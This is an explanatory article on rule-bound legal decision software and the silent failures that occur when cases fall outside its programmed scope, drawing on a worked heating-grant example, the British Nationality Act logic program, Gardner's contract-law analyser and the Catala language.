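# Rule-bound AI systems in legal decision-making: what happens when a case falls outside their programmed scope

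## What it means for a case to fall outside a legal decision program

A tax office may let software assess a simple return, and a benefits agency may let it calculate a weekly payment. A *rule-bound system* is software that decides or drafts a legal outcome using only rules, data fields or instructions that its designers fixed in advance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, gives the example of a system that calculates a rate of payment using a formula in legislation. Such a system usually still issues a decision when a person's circumstances are ones its designers did not provide for.

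### From a person's situation to a decision

Under an invented statute on winter heating, a person aged 67 or over who lives alone and has a monthly income below 1,000 euros receives a grant of 300 euros. Compensation for an injury does not count as income. A tenant whose rent includes heating receives nothing, and an applicant with chronic lung disease receives 500 euros. The grants office may pay someone whose income is over the limit if a refusal would cause hardship.

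A programmer who has to automate this starts with a form. It has five fields: date of birth, number of people at the address, monthly income, heating included in the rent (yes or no), chronic lung disease (yes or no). The program takes the five values, runs down a list of rules and stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the applicant is under 67 today, or more than one person lives at the address, or monthly income is 1,000 euros or more, refuse.
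2. If the rent includes heating, refuse.
3. If the applicant has chronic lung disease, pay 500 euros.
4. Otherwise, pay 300 euros.

If a 71-year-old woman lives alone on 850 euros a month and answers "no" twice, the program reaches line 4, and she learns by letter that she will receive 300 euros. The program decides her case quickly and correctly.

Most of the legal reasoning in her case took place before she applied. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* describes this as a general pattern in which designers reduce every future case to a set of variables and assume these cover everything that could matter. That assumption causes the rest of the problems.

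### Programmed scope and legal scope

The *programmed scope* of the heating system is the set of cases its rules and input fields can represent correctly. Programmers determine this scope, largely by what they put on the form. The system's *legal scope*, which legislatures and courts determine, is the set of cases the law allows it to decide.

In Australia, a computer system needs express authority in legislation before it may make an administrative decision, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which is for officials who commission federal bills. The authorising provision must set out which decisions it covers. Suppose the heating statute lets the computer award grants but leaves refusals to staff. If the computer refuses an applicant with 5,000 euros a month, the refusal is unlawful even though the arithmetic is correct, because no person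 made the decision. Conversely, the law might let the computer decide a case that its five fields cannot describe.

A *boundary failure* is a wrong or unlawful outcome that occurs because a case falls outside the programmed or the legal scope. At least four kinds can occur with the heating grant.

### Missing fields, missing rules

A widow of 80 receives a pension of 900 euros a month and another 200 euros a month in compensation for an injury. Under the statute she should get the grant. But the form has one box for income, she truthfully enters 1,100, and line 1 rejects her application. Her legal entitlement depends on the source of the money, which no field records.

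Sometimes the form collects all the necessary facts, but the rules don't settle the case. The statute sets a minimum age but doesn't say on what date the applicant must have reached it, so it's unclear whether a woman who applies in November and turns 67 in January qualifies. The programmer had to choose a date and wrote "today". In programs made of logical statements, a convention may fill the gap instead, such as negation as failure, which treats anything the program cannot prove as false.

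Rules can also conflict. A tenant with lung disease whose rent includes heating qualifies for 500 euros under one provision and for nothing under another, and the statute does not specify which takes precedence. In the program, the order of the lines determines the result, so she gets nothing as it is written but would get the 500 euros if lines 2 and 3 were swapped.

### Open texture

Another applicant's grandson sleeps on her sofa four nights a week, and the wording of the condition does not settle whether she lives alone. A lawyer would look for a court ruling or consider what the condition is for. The form accepts only a number, so she unknowingly answers a legal question when she types 1 or 2.

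*Open texture* is the uncertainty at the edges of a legal term, where its wording does not settle whether it applies. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, a paper on tasks that resist automation, traces the phrase to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who used it in 1961. Hart's best-known example, from a 1958 article, is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words need a "core of settled meaning" for people to communicate at all, but that a "penumbra of debatable cases" surrounds this core.

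Some of this vagueness is deliberate. According to *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are meant to resist formalisation, so that they leave room for context and changing norms. The paper lists tax, financial regulation and data protection among the areas of law that suit code, and constitutional interpretation among those that don't. Sorting by area is probably too coarse, because a scheme that looks ideal for code can still depend on a vague term, as a heating grant does when it requires that the applicant "lives alone".

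Courts narrow the penumbra over time. In Hart's account, as *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) presents it, each ruling on a disputed phrase becomes a reference point for the next dispute. A fixed program reflects a new ruling only if someone revises it afterward.

The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought the problem could arise even when a rule's words were clear. Fuller (1958) asked in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* whether Hart's rule would exclude a working Second World War truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. In his other example, which applies even better to software, a statute punishes sleeping in a railway station with a five-dollar fine. One man nods off sitting upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked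 whether a judge who fined only the second man would be unfaithful to the law. A program with a single field for "asleep" would fine the first man and let the second go.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, prefers the example of the passenger asleep in the station to that of the truck on a pedestal. Whether the truck is still a vehicle is debatable, but the passenger was clearly asleep. Applying the rule's clear wording to him gives a foolish result, which is a different problem from open texture. Schauer's starker example is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a grandson stood to inherit under the will of the grandfather he had killed. The majority and the dissenting judge agreed that the statute, read literally, gave him the property, but the majority declined to follow the literal reading. A probate program that checked for the statute's exceptions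 of fraud, duress and incapacity would have awarded him the property.

Whether that program would have failed depends on the legal system around it. Schauer sees the deeper issue between Hart and Fuller as how formal a legal system is, which varies from system to system. If the courts interpret statutes by their purpose, the killer's claim falls outside the programmed scope. If they follow the literal wording, the program has applied the law correctly, and any complaint about the result should go to the legislature.

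### Discretion, and law that has moved on

*Discretion* is a power the law gives a decision-maker to choose among outcomes after weighing the circumstances. The heating statute grants this power in its last sentence, under which the office "may" pay someone over the limit. Discretion differs from open texture, although both call for judgement. A court can ultimately rule on whether the woman with the grandson lives alone, while the hardship power leaves the office more than one lawful answer.

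A man with 1,040 euros a month and heavy medical bills has no right to the grant, but the office could decide to pay him. Line 1 rejects him before anyone considers doing so. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion, which means applying fixed criteria so rigidly that the authority never makes the choice the law gave it. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Australia's Administrative Review Council took the view in 2004 that systems which make decisions themselves generally suit only the non-discretionary parts of a decision. The Ombudsman acknowledges that the courts have not given definitive guidance on whether a person must exercise every discretion, and tells agencies to get outside legal advice before they automate any.

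Software can narrow the options of the person who nominally makes a decision. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* describes decision tools whose design constrained legally relevant options across many cases and shaped the reasoning in the official record.

A change in the law can put even ordinary applicants outside the programmed scope. Suppose the legislature raises the income limit from 1,000 to 1,100 euros, effective 1 January, but the program still uses the old figure. Updating the figure only partly solves the problem, because the old limit still applies to a December claim that the office decides in February. The Ombudsman therefore wants systems that can run earlier versions of their rules where the law requires backdated decisions.

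### Why the program gives no warning

The widow, the tenant and the man with the medical bills all get a normal letter. These are *silent failures*, boundary failures in which the system issues an ordinary-looking decision and gives no warning. Failures are silent by default because line 4 begins with "otherwise", so every valid set of inputs leads to some result. The program can check that the date of birth is a date and the income is a number, and 1,100 passes that check. To test whether the five values describe the applicant adequately, it would need information that those values do not contain.

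*Fundamental Limits on Automation of Legal Reasoning*, an undated research note, illustrates this with Hart's rule banning vehicles from a park. The designer provides two inputs: whether the thing is a vehicle, and whether it is in the park. If somebody asks about an ambulance, a human expert would think of an exception for emergencies. The program lacks the knowledge needed to detect that its answer is odd, and the user has nowhere to enter what sort of vehicle it is. Restricting the inputs makes them easy to process, but it also removes the evidence that the case is unusual. The Ombudsman warns agencies about the same effect on forms, where narrow questions can lead to a decision based on too little information without anyone realising that more was needed.

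One remedy in the research note, from the legal-technology writer Richard Susskind, is to let only lawyers use such systems, since they ought to recognise an odd answer. That may work in a law firm, but a grants office that automates to save staff time is unlikely to have lawyers run the system. Another remedy in the note is to automate only strictly interpreted areas of law, where further factors seldom matter.

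That leaves the applicant to notice, which is hard because she would have to know that the statute excludes compensation. As Diver points out, people may also take a program's output as accurate or binding when it is only one interpretation of the law.

### Officials, and the argument about strict rules

An official might well have asked the widow where the 200 euros came from. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) builds a theory on this difference. It draws on the political scientist Michael Lipsky's work on "street-level bureaucrats", the police officers, teachers and judges who decide each day how a policy applies to the person in front of them. In a novel case, such an official can rethink what a rule covers before deciding, whereas an algorithm applies the rule as it stands and is corrected only afterwards, if at all. For example, once Facebook's moderators had to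 allow pictures of breastfeeding, they argued over whether a picture counts if the baby is not eating. An automated nudity filter removes some of these photographs without any such argument. The paper is mainly about systems that learn from data, but its point seems, if anything, stronger for four fixed lines of if-then rules, which do not change with experience.

Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that an official's freedom can lead to unfair decisions. Judges might dismiss cases against white people more readily than cases against others. Women ask for exceptions less often than men, so even a generous official can end up favouring men. Officials can also come to apply the same rules differently without any prejudice. Schauer recalls that umpires in baseball's two major leagues used to call strikes differently under the same rulebook.

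Strict rules answer these faults directly. Two applicants with the same five values get the same result, regardless of who is on duty or how well either applicant pleads, and both can work it out in advance. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* ties this predictability to the avoidance of arbitrariness and abuse of power, since a clerk without discretion cannot take bribes for using it or turn it against anyone. Strict rules also speed up decisions, which matters because a heating grant that arrives in April is of little use. Schauer defends literal rule-following if it is candid. Precise language can often constrain a decision, and sometimes should, but a judge who makes a real choice should not present it as compulsion. By that standard, the tenant with lung disease has a fair complaint, because the order of two lines of code determined the outcome, and that choice looks like a calculation.

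Legislators can also change the law to suit the program. Diver quotes a description of the Danish approach, under which statutes should use simple rules and unambiguous terms where possible, so that fewer cases need an official's judgement. A heating statute on this model would count registered residents instead of using the phrase "lives alone". Fewer cases would be doubtful, but some people who qualify under the present wording would lawfully lose the grant. Diver worries that policies that are hard to code may drop off the agenda.

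The main objection to strict automation is that treating the values on a form equally does not always treat people equally. The widow and a woman with a pension of 1,100 euros have entered the same number, but the law distinguishes between them. Scale makes this worse, because a clerk's misreading affects only that clerk's files, whereas the Office of Parliamentary Counsel lists among the risks of automation "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period". Legal scholarship of the 2000s also doubted perfect enforcement itself. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a study of automated ball and strike calls, takes up its argument that even a clear rule may need human judgement in an emergency, and that social and economic life depends on some routine rule-breaking.

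Neither side wins this in general. Much turns on how many applicants are unusual, and on whether anyone can put a wrong decision right.

### Getting a case out of the program

An *override* is a human decision-maker's power to replace the system's result in a particular case. Australian provisions typically treat the computer's decision as that of a nominated official, so that someone is accountable for it, but a clerk who sees only the same five values as the system has little reason to override it. An *exit route* is a defined way for a case to leave automated processing and reach a person. On the heating form, it could be a box marked "my circumstances are different", provided that a trained officer reads what people write in it.

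In *judicial review*, a court examines whether a public body's decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. The widow should win, because the statute excludes her compensation from income. The man with the medical bills could at most expect the court to send his case back for the office to consider the hardship power properly.

*Abstention* means that the system itself declines to decide a case, usually referring it to a person. A designer could add a line to the heating program that sends every applicant within 200 euros of the income limit to a clerk. This is a crude version of the confidence thresholds that designers set for statistical models. The rule would refer the widow at 1,100 euros and the man at 1,040. It would also refer the woman of 71 with 850 euros, whose case was easy, and it would miss the woman with the grandson if she has 700 euros a month and typed 2.

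## The British Nationality Act program and Gardner's test for hard questions

A grants office that refers every applicant near the income limit to a clerk is guessing which cases are doubtful. In the 1980s, two research projects examined more closely what a rule-bound system can and cannot settle. A group at Imperial College London translated most of the British Nationality Act into logic to see whether a computer could apply it as written. At Stanford, Anne Gardner wrote a program meant to identify the questions it should leave to people.

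### A statute in 500 rules

The British Nationality Act 1981 came into force on 1 January 1983. That summer Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College, spent two months translating about 50 of its 73 pages into logic, without expert legal help. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) describe the work as an experiment to test whether the logic behind Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, was suitable for expressing and applying legislation. They chose this Act because it was controversial and fairly self-contained, and because courts had not yet ruled on it.

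The complete Act came to about 500 rules, too many for the microcomputers the group used. The version that ran in December 1983 had about 150 rules on how people acquire citizenship and fitted into 128 kilobytes of memory.

Section 1(1) makes a child born in the United Kingdom a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a citizen or is settled in the country. Simplified and reworded, with capital letters standing for any person or date, the rules look like this:

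1. P becomes a citizen on date D under section 1(1) if P's birthplace is the United Kingdom, and P's date of birth is D, and D is 1 January 1983 or later, and P has a qualifying parent on D.
2. P has a qualifying parent on D if Q is a parent of P and Q is a British citizen on D.
3. P has a qualifying parent on D if Q is a parent of P and Q is settled in the United Kingdom on D.
4. P is a citizen on date E if P is alive on E, and P became a citizen on some date D no later than E, and not (P lost citizenship between D and E).

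Each rule has one conclusion, which follows if all its conditions hold. Rules 2 and 3 are alternative ways of reaching the same conclusion.

Sergot and colleagues print a sample dialogue in which a user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program starts from that conclusion and works backwards to the facts it needs. Rule 4 requires that Peter was alive on that day and had already become a citizen. After the user confirms that he had not died, the program moves to rule 1. Peter was born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, four months after the Act came into force, so the only requirement left to establish is a qualifying parent.

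Rule 2 needs a parent who was a British citizen on 3 May 1983, and the user names William as the father. William was born in 1952, too early for rule 1, so the program searches the other routes to citizenship. The user replies that William was neither a foundling nor adopted. On 31 December 1982, however, he was a "citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies", an older status, and had the right to live in the UK. Under section 11(1), such people became British citizens when the Act came into force. William therefore satisfies rule 2, and Peter satisfies rule 1. Rule 4 also requires that Peter has not lost his citizenship. The user answers that he has never renounced it or been deprived of it, and the program confirms that he is a citizen under section 1(1).

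At any question, the user can type "why" to see which rule depends on the answer, and at the end can type "how" to see the chain of rules that led to the result. Applicants for the heating grant received no such explanation with their letters.

Writing the rules took much trial and error. Under the Act a man was the father only of his legitimate children, but a child could become legitimate later if the parents married. The group therefore had to replace "Q is a parent of P" with "Q is a parent of P on date D", and to change every rule that mentioned a parent. As the number of rules grew, the ease of making a change became, in their words, "largely a matter of luck". They also had to fill gaps in the Act. For example, the Act does not state when a person who qualifies under section 1(1) becomes a citizen, so they assumed it happens at birth.

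### When "not proved" becomes "false"

To apply the "not" in rule 4, the program searches for every way Peter could have lost his citizenship. It finds none and treats the loss as false, without proving that he kept his citizenship. This is *negation as failure*, under which "not Q" holds when every attempt to show Q fails. It is easy to implement and runs quickly, but it is justified only under a *closed-world assumption*, that anything not known is false. People read a railway timetable the same way. If it lists no train at 3 a.m., they conclude that none runs, because they trust that the timetable is complete.

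This assumption works well for exceptions. Section 11(2) excludes some people from the group that became citizens automatically in 1983. If nothing shows that William is one of them, it is natural to assume the exception does not apply to him. But Sergot and colleagues warn that the assumption fails if there is a way of becoming a citizen that the Act does not mention, and that it is notoriously hard to find every legal provision relevant to a case. A program that left out such a route would wrongly answer "no" when asked whether someone who had used it was a citizen.

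Section 1(2) of the British Nationality Act covers newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom. "Unless the contrary is shown", the law treats such a baby as born there after the Act came into force, to a parent who was a citizen or settled. Nobody has to prove anything about the parents for the baby to be a citizen.

A direct translation of the provision contains two conditions, each with two negations:

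- not (the baby was not born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force)
- not (the baby was not born to a qualifying parent)

In ordinary logic the two negations would cancel, and someone would have to prove that the baby had a qualifying parent. The outer "not" therefore has to mean that nobody has shown the contrary. Negation as failure has that meaning, and here it matches the law.

The problem comes from the inner "not". Suppose the programmer uses negation as failure there too, and a baby is found on a doorstep with both parents unknown. The program has no information about either parent, so it finds no qualifying parent and treats "the baby was not born to a qualifying parent" as true. This counts as showing the contrary, so the outer condition fails and the baby does not become a citizen. As Sergot and colleagues point out, this is the opposite of the Act's intended result.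 The program refuses citizenship because the parents' identity is missing, which is the situation the provision is for. In an office that used this version, the error would be a silent failure.

The group repaired the rule by replacing the inner negations with facts that someone could positively show. "Not born in the United Kingdom" became "born outside the United Kingdom". The new rule also required a known father and a known mother, neither of whom qualified. If either was unknown, the baby became a citizen at once. If both were known, the program asked the user whether they had failed to qualify. The program could in theory have worked this out from the Act, but there were too many possibilities to write down. Sergot and colleagues thought the solution reasonable for most practical purposes, though "not entirely satisfactory".

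The work also exposed a gap in the Act. If the parents come forward years later and neither qualified, the conclusion that the child was a citizen has to be withdrawn. The drafters do not seem to have anticipated this, since the Act has no provision for it.

Three years later Robert Kowalski, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, proposed a general safeguard in *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation*. He thought negation as failure was flawed because it assumes that a list of rules is complete whether or not anyone meant it to be. He suggested that programmers declare explicitly when they have entered every rule for a concept, and that the program use negation as failure only for those concepts. Section 37(4) of the Act is a declaration of this kind, since it provides that nobody can hold Commonwealth citizenship or the status of British subject except under the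 Act. The safeguard deals with missing law, so it would not on its own have helped the baby on the doorstep, whose case lacked a fact about her parents.

### Vague words and a minister's discretion

The Act uses open-textured phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" without defining them. The group handled these in the simplest way they could think of. The program treats the vague condition as met and attaches it to the answer, so that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character". The reader can see which question is still open. A hurried reader may overlook the "if", but the heating form did not show that any question was open.

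The group considered adding rules of thumb drawn from earlier cases but deliberately left them out. Popple (1990), in *Legal Expert Systems*, explains that such rules do not remove the difficulty, because a rule that defines a vague term is likely to contain other vague terms, which need rules of their own. The alternative is to ask the user what the term means, but Popple thinks this works only if the user is a legal expert, so it would not work for a benefits applicant.

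Discretion was easier to represent than the group had expected. Section 3(4) lets the Secretary of State, in special circumstances, treat a reference to twelve months as a reference to six years. The programmers wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another that applies only if the Secretary of State has decided to use the power. The minister still makes the decision, and the program works out what follows from it. The heating program could have handled its hardship power the same way, with a field recording whether an official had considered hardship and what they had decided.

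Kowalski found that rules of the form "A if B" could not capture at all another provision on discretion, section 44(2), under which the Secretary of State need not give reasons for a discretionary decision. Sadri also left out some parts of the Act that concerned the Secretary of State's discretionary decisions.

Sergot and colleagues never meant to turn the program into a fully functional system, and they tested it on only a limited number of real and hypothetical people. They wrote that they had not attempted the "much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning", only the mechanical application of rules to individual cases. They thought such programs could help with drafting by letting lawmakers test the consequences of rules before enacting them. Home Office officials who had worked on the Act made a similar observation when they saw a demonstration in January 1984.

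### Leith's objection

The experiment became a model for others. In *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming Workshop at the ICLP 94 Conference*, an overview of the field, Tiscornia (1995) counts it among the first and best-known attempts to put legislation into logic. The experiment's most persistent critic was Philip Leith of Queen's University Belfast, who had moved from computer science to law. In a 1986 article, he accused the Imperial College team of a "muddled view of the legal process".

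Leith (2010) returned to the argument in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*. *Legal expert systems* were programs meant to give a lawyer's advice from encoded rules. Leith argues that to build one this way, a designer has to believe that law has an agreed core that somebody can find and encode. He blames Hart's picture of a settled core of meaning for making lawyers receptive to the idea. In his view, law is a contest in which each side disputes the other's evidence and, when enough money is at stake, its reading of the law. The meaning of a rule shifts with each dispute, while the encoded rule stays the same. He finds it ludicrous to imagine two people in court, each waving a printout in their own favor.

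Some of Leith's evidence comes from interviews that he and a colleague, John Morison, conducted with barristers. The barristers valued knowledge of procedure more than knowledge of the rules themselves. One said that the outcome of almost every case depended on the judge.

Popple adds that courts read even a new statute in the light of earlier decisions, so the Nationality Act was less free of case law than it looked in 1983. In *Computer-Aided Law?*, the programmer Philip Greenspun points out that American scholars spend years condensing court decisions into clear general rules, known as Restatements, yet no judge has to follow one unless a legislature adopts it. If the best legal minds cannot rewrite the law in English with binding effect, he asks, why should anyone expect useful legal conclusions from a version in a much poorer formal language?

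Kowalski defended his approach in *The Guardian* in 1987. Marek Sergot, the 1986 paper's lead author, responded in a 2002 portrait of Kowalski and, by Leith's account, dismissed most or all of the criticisms. Gordon (1989) gives a more modest defence in *Issue Spotting in a System for Searching Interpretation Spaces*. He accepts that most earlier programs rested on a discredited theory of law as mechanical deduction, but says that their developers usually knew this and expected people to use the programs to test interpretations, not to decide cases. That defence fits the disclaimers in the 1986 paper but not Sergot's 1982 claim, quoted by Leith, that law expressed in suitable logic can function as a program that interprets the law.

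Leith seems right about that larger claim. When the group assumed that citizenship begins at birth, they were interpreting the law, and the program merely applied their interpretation. But his argument is weaker against applying rules mechanically to ordinary cases such as Peter's, where there is little to dispute. Barristers mostly see cases that someone thought worth contesting, while an office that handles citizenship or benefits also sees the rest.

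Leith also cites the expert systems built in the 1980s. The Latent Damage System, by Phillip Capper and Richard Susskind, covered six dense pages of legislation on time limits for claims, and reached the public. CASE, meant to help magistrates with sentencing, never got past demonstrations. By 2000, Leith reports, most researchers had lowered their expectations and begun to speak of "decision support systems". He complains that the Alvey Programme, a British government research scheme that supported this and much other work, spent £200 million of public money.

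However, lack of use is weak evidence for a theory about the nature of law. Mycin, a 1970s medical program that helped choose antibiotics, did well in the laboratory but also went unused on hospital wards, which its developer attributed largely to doctors' preference for working in their own way. Leith also quotes Kowalski's admission in 2001 that logic programming had failed to live up to some of its promises. That does not settle the matter either, because Kowalski was explaining why programmers had not given up conventional languages.

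### Gardner's easy and hard questions

*The Design of a Legal Analysis Program* (Gardner, 1983) describes a system designed from the start to allow for disagreement among lawyers. The system would separate the questions it had enough information to resolve from those that competent lawyers could argue either way. It would abstain on the second group but show where the disagreement lay.

The finished program, which she described in a book in 1987, dealt with offer and acceptance, the part of contract law that determines whether an exchange of messages has produced a contract. Her material came from law school examinations. Greenspun recounts the problem that runs through the book:

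On 1 July a buyer telegraphs a seller that he has customers for salt and needs a carload immediately. He asks whether the seller will supply it at $2.40 per hundredweight. On 12 July the seller wires back "Accept your offer", specifying immediate shipment and cash on delivery. The next day the buyer airmails a purchase order accepting "Seller's offer of July 12", but its small print allows 30 days for payment. Later that day someone else offers him salt at $2.30, and he wires the seller to ignore the purchase order, rejecting the seller's offer. The telegram arrives at once, and the purchase order arrives a day later.

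It is unclear whether the two parties have a contract, or even which message was the offer. Gardner first translated the messages into logical formulas by hand. The program then processed the events in order, moving through a network of four legal states, such as "no legal relations" and "offer pending". Each move depended on rules. For example, the program could move from no legal relations to a pending offer only if an event met nine conditions.

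Some conditions used terms defined by further rules, which Gardner's program applied. Others used terms that no rule defined, such as "reasonably certain" as applied to the terms of an offer. In its account of Gardner's work, the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law (IAAIL) describes this as the point at which "the rules run out". The program then compared the facts with stored example cases, all of which Gardner regarded as clear. If the facts matched an example, the question was easy and the program answered it. Otherwise, the question remained hard.

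Where lawyers read a legal rule in more than one way, Gardner entered each reading separately and marked the set as "competing". If the readings led to different results, the program kept each result as a possibility.

Even when a rule gave an answer, Gardner's program checked it against the stored cases. Gordon explains that the program treated rules as defaults that cases could call into question. If a case that matched the facts supported the opposite answer, the program classified the question as hard and recorded both answers. The British Nationality Act program had no comparable check because it held no cases that could contradict a rule.

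The result was a tree in which each fork marked a hard question and its possible answers. Easy questions did not appear because the program had already settled them. On the buyer's first telegram, the program found eight branches. The telegram was an offer in one and not an offer in the other seven, sometimes for silly reasons, such as treating the buyer's remark that he had customers for salt as the act of offering. Two of the seven deserved attention. In one, the terms were not reasonably certain, and in the other, they were certain but the buyer did not seem ready to commit himself. Since both led to the same legal state, the program merged them, which left one branch with an offer pending and one without. After all the messages, there were nine alternative accounts of where the parties stood.

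Greenspun regards this pruning as essential because a person has to read the tree, and a list of thousands of mostly absurd possibilities would be useless. His figures show that the program could reduce the salt problem to a manageable size. They do not show whether an examiner would have picked out the same hard questions, or how often the program would have classified a question as easy when a good student saw room for argument.

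### Disagreement about what is hard

The program's output depends on a distinction between easy and hard questions that lawyers can also dispute. Gordon reports Leith's 1985 argument that there are no clear cases at all. Hart's followers admit that no method exists for identifying the valid rules or the certain core of a rule, and Leith reasons that without one, nobody can show that a case falls inside the core. Popple cites another critic, Robert Moles, who considers every legal concept open-textured, even "corporation" or "dividend".

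Their view implies that having a program classify any question as easy means taking sides, which seems too strong in practice. Greenspun observes that nobody will dispute that accepting a pending offer produces a contract, and that the real argument is about whether a telegraphed rejection overtakes an acceptance in the post. But a question can become hard when someone has a reason to press it. One of Leith's barristers described licensing cases, in which businesses with money at stake contest every point and earlier rulings have defined every word of the statute. The same wording might go unchallenged in a dispute over a smaller sum.

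A question's importance also depends on what a party is trying to prove. Gordon defines an issue as a statement that would help establish a particular conclusion and is not yet an accepted assumption. Whether the terms of the buyer's first telegram were certain is crucial to a seller who claims that his reply completed the contract, but it no longer matters if both sides agree that the telegram was only an enquiry.

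Drawing on her experience with a real case, Gardner later argued in *Rules and Cases for Legal Reasoning* that programs must also allow for disagreement about a rule's logical structure, and must be able to reason with the rule even when that structure is uncertain. Her 1987 program could compare competing readings only if she had noticed them and entered them beforehand.

Translating the facts into formulas raises the same difficulty. Gardner encoded the seller's telegram as presupposing an existing offer and accepting it. Another lawyer might read "Accept your offer" as a businessman's loose way of making his own offer, and would encode it differently. Whoever prepares the input therefore settles part of the argument before the program runs.

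Marking a hard question as easy is the more serious mistake because it may cause a silent failure, whereas the opposite mistake only makes a person spend time on a case that the software could have handled. A cautious designer could therefore store fewer examples, so that fewer questions count as settled. Even then, Gardner's procedure would not help the widow with the injury compensation, because the income on her form matches a clear case of someone over the limit.

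## Catala: a programming language that reports gaps and conflicts in the rules

The heating program gave nothing to a tenant with chronic lung disease only because it checked her rent before her health. In Catala, a programming language for tax and benefit law, a conflict between rules like this one stops the program. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents the language as a way to turn statutes into working code while keeping their structure.

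### General rules first, exceptions later

The Catala paper's main example is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which covers the profit from selling a home. Paragraph (a) exempts the profit from income tax if the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Paragraph (b) limits that exemption, so applying (a) alone may give the wrong tax. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the exemption at $250,000, (b)(2) raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples filing jointly, and (b)(3) cancels the exemption if the seller already used it for another sale in the past two years.

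Programmers usually work in the opposite order, with special cases first and a catch-all at the end, as in the heating program. They have to rearrange a statute to code it, which makes it hard to tell which lines of code belong to which paragraph. A Catala program keeps the statute's order, with the code for each paragraph directly below its text. The designers want a lawyer and a programmer to write each program together.

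The underlying idea came from Sarah Lawsky, a professor of tax law at Northwestern University, who argued that a form of *default logic* suits statutes best. Unlike ordinary logic, default logic allows a new fact to cancel a conclusion, because its rules have the form "if A holds and nothing known rules out C, conclude C". The grants office can conclude from an applicant's age, income and household that she gets 300 euros, then withdraw that conclusion when it learns that her rent includes heating. Lawsky's preferred version also ranks the rules for cases where several could apply at once.

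### Four possible results

Catala's basic construct is a *default*, which has a list of exceptions, a condition and a consequence. Merigoux and colleagues write it like this:

⟨exception 1, …, exception n | condition :- consequence⟩

The program works out the exceptions first:

1. If exactly one exception applies, its value is the result, and the program ignores the condition and the consequence.
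2. If two or more exceptions apply, the program stops with a conflict error.
3. If no exception applies and the condition is true, the result is the consequence.
4. If no exception applies and the condition is false, the result is empty.

For the heating grant, let "qualifies" mean that the applicant is 67 or over, lives alone and has less than 1,000 euros a month. The default then has these parts:

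- Exception 1: if the applicant qualifies and the rent includes heating, 0 euros
- Exception 2: if the applicant qualifies and has chronic lung disease, 500 euros
- Condition: the applicant qualifies
- Consequence: 300 euros

Four applicants, all over 67 and living alone, produce the four results:

| Applicant | Exceptions that apply | Qualifies? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 euros a month, lung disease, pays for her own heating | Exception 2 | Yes | 500 euros |
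| 800 euros a month, lung disease, rent includes heating | Both | Yes | Conflict error |
| 850 euros a month, healthy, pays for her own heating | None | Yes | 300 euros |
| 1,040 euros a month, no lung disease, pays for his own heating | None | No | Empty |

The word "qualifies" has to appear in each exception because the program skips the condition once an exception applies. If the programmer left it out of exception 2, a 40-year-old with lung disease would get 500 euros. The program would report no error, because only one exception applies to him.

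An empty result is often harmless. Exception 2 is empty for anyone without lung disease, and the program moves on. It stops only if the whole default is empty and the program needs an amount.

To resolve the tenant's conflict, the programmer must declare that one exception overrides the other. Some statutes make that ranking clear, but the heating statute doesn't, so the office first needs a legal answer. Merigoux and colleagues originally let programs compare priorities while running, but dropped this because it made the language's behaviour almost impossible to explain. Programmers now fix the ranking when they write the code.

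### What a stopped program is worth

The conflict error exposes a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed. The message shows where the clashing rules are, so a lawyer can go straight to the provisions behind them. But the language only stops the calculation. The office still has to set up a way to send the tenant's file to someone who can decide it.

Catala accepts a program that contains an unresolved conflict between two exceptions and reports the conflict only when a case triggers both. Unless somebody tests that combination beforehand, a real tenant will be the first to run into it.

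A computer can generate test cases in bulk. In *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*, Morris (2020) encoded Canadian copyright rules in a language other than Catala. He had the program search a wide range of invented facts for situations that would produce the outcome of a 2007 Supreme Court case, an outcome he treats as a "bug" in the law. It found three, including the one in the case. Testing a whole tax system this way is much harder. In *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, Merigoux (2022), one of Catala's designers, notes that the French income tax program has several thousand input variables and that a lawyer has to work out the correct answer to each test by hand.

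Gaps are easier to hide than conflicts. A grants office has to refuse some applicants, and it won't want the program to stop for everyone with 5,000 euros a month. The obvious fix is to add a rule that sets the grant at 0 euros for anyone who does not qualify. The result is then never empty, so the man with 1,040 euros and heavy medical bills gets an ordinary refusal without anyone considering hardship.

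Catala sets every yes-or-no condition to false unless a rule makes it true, which its designers regard as how the law works. If the programmer forgets one of the ways to qualify, the program returns "no" for applicants who qualify only that way, much as the British Nationality Act program does under negation as failure. Catala can therefore report a missing amount but not a missing route to eligibility, which is probably the worse omission for a person who needs the money.

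### French benefits and income tax

Merigoux and colleagues tested Catala on French family benefits, which depend on a household's children, income and location. The rules are in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The Catala version is about 1,500 lines long, including the legal text.

Its results matched those of the official online simulator on every test case. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the team examined the code behind it, which comes from an open-source project called OpenFisca. They found that the code omitted a rule exempting families with one child in France's overseas territories from the income cap. OpenFisca corrected the mistake after the team reported it.

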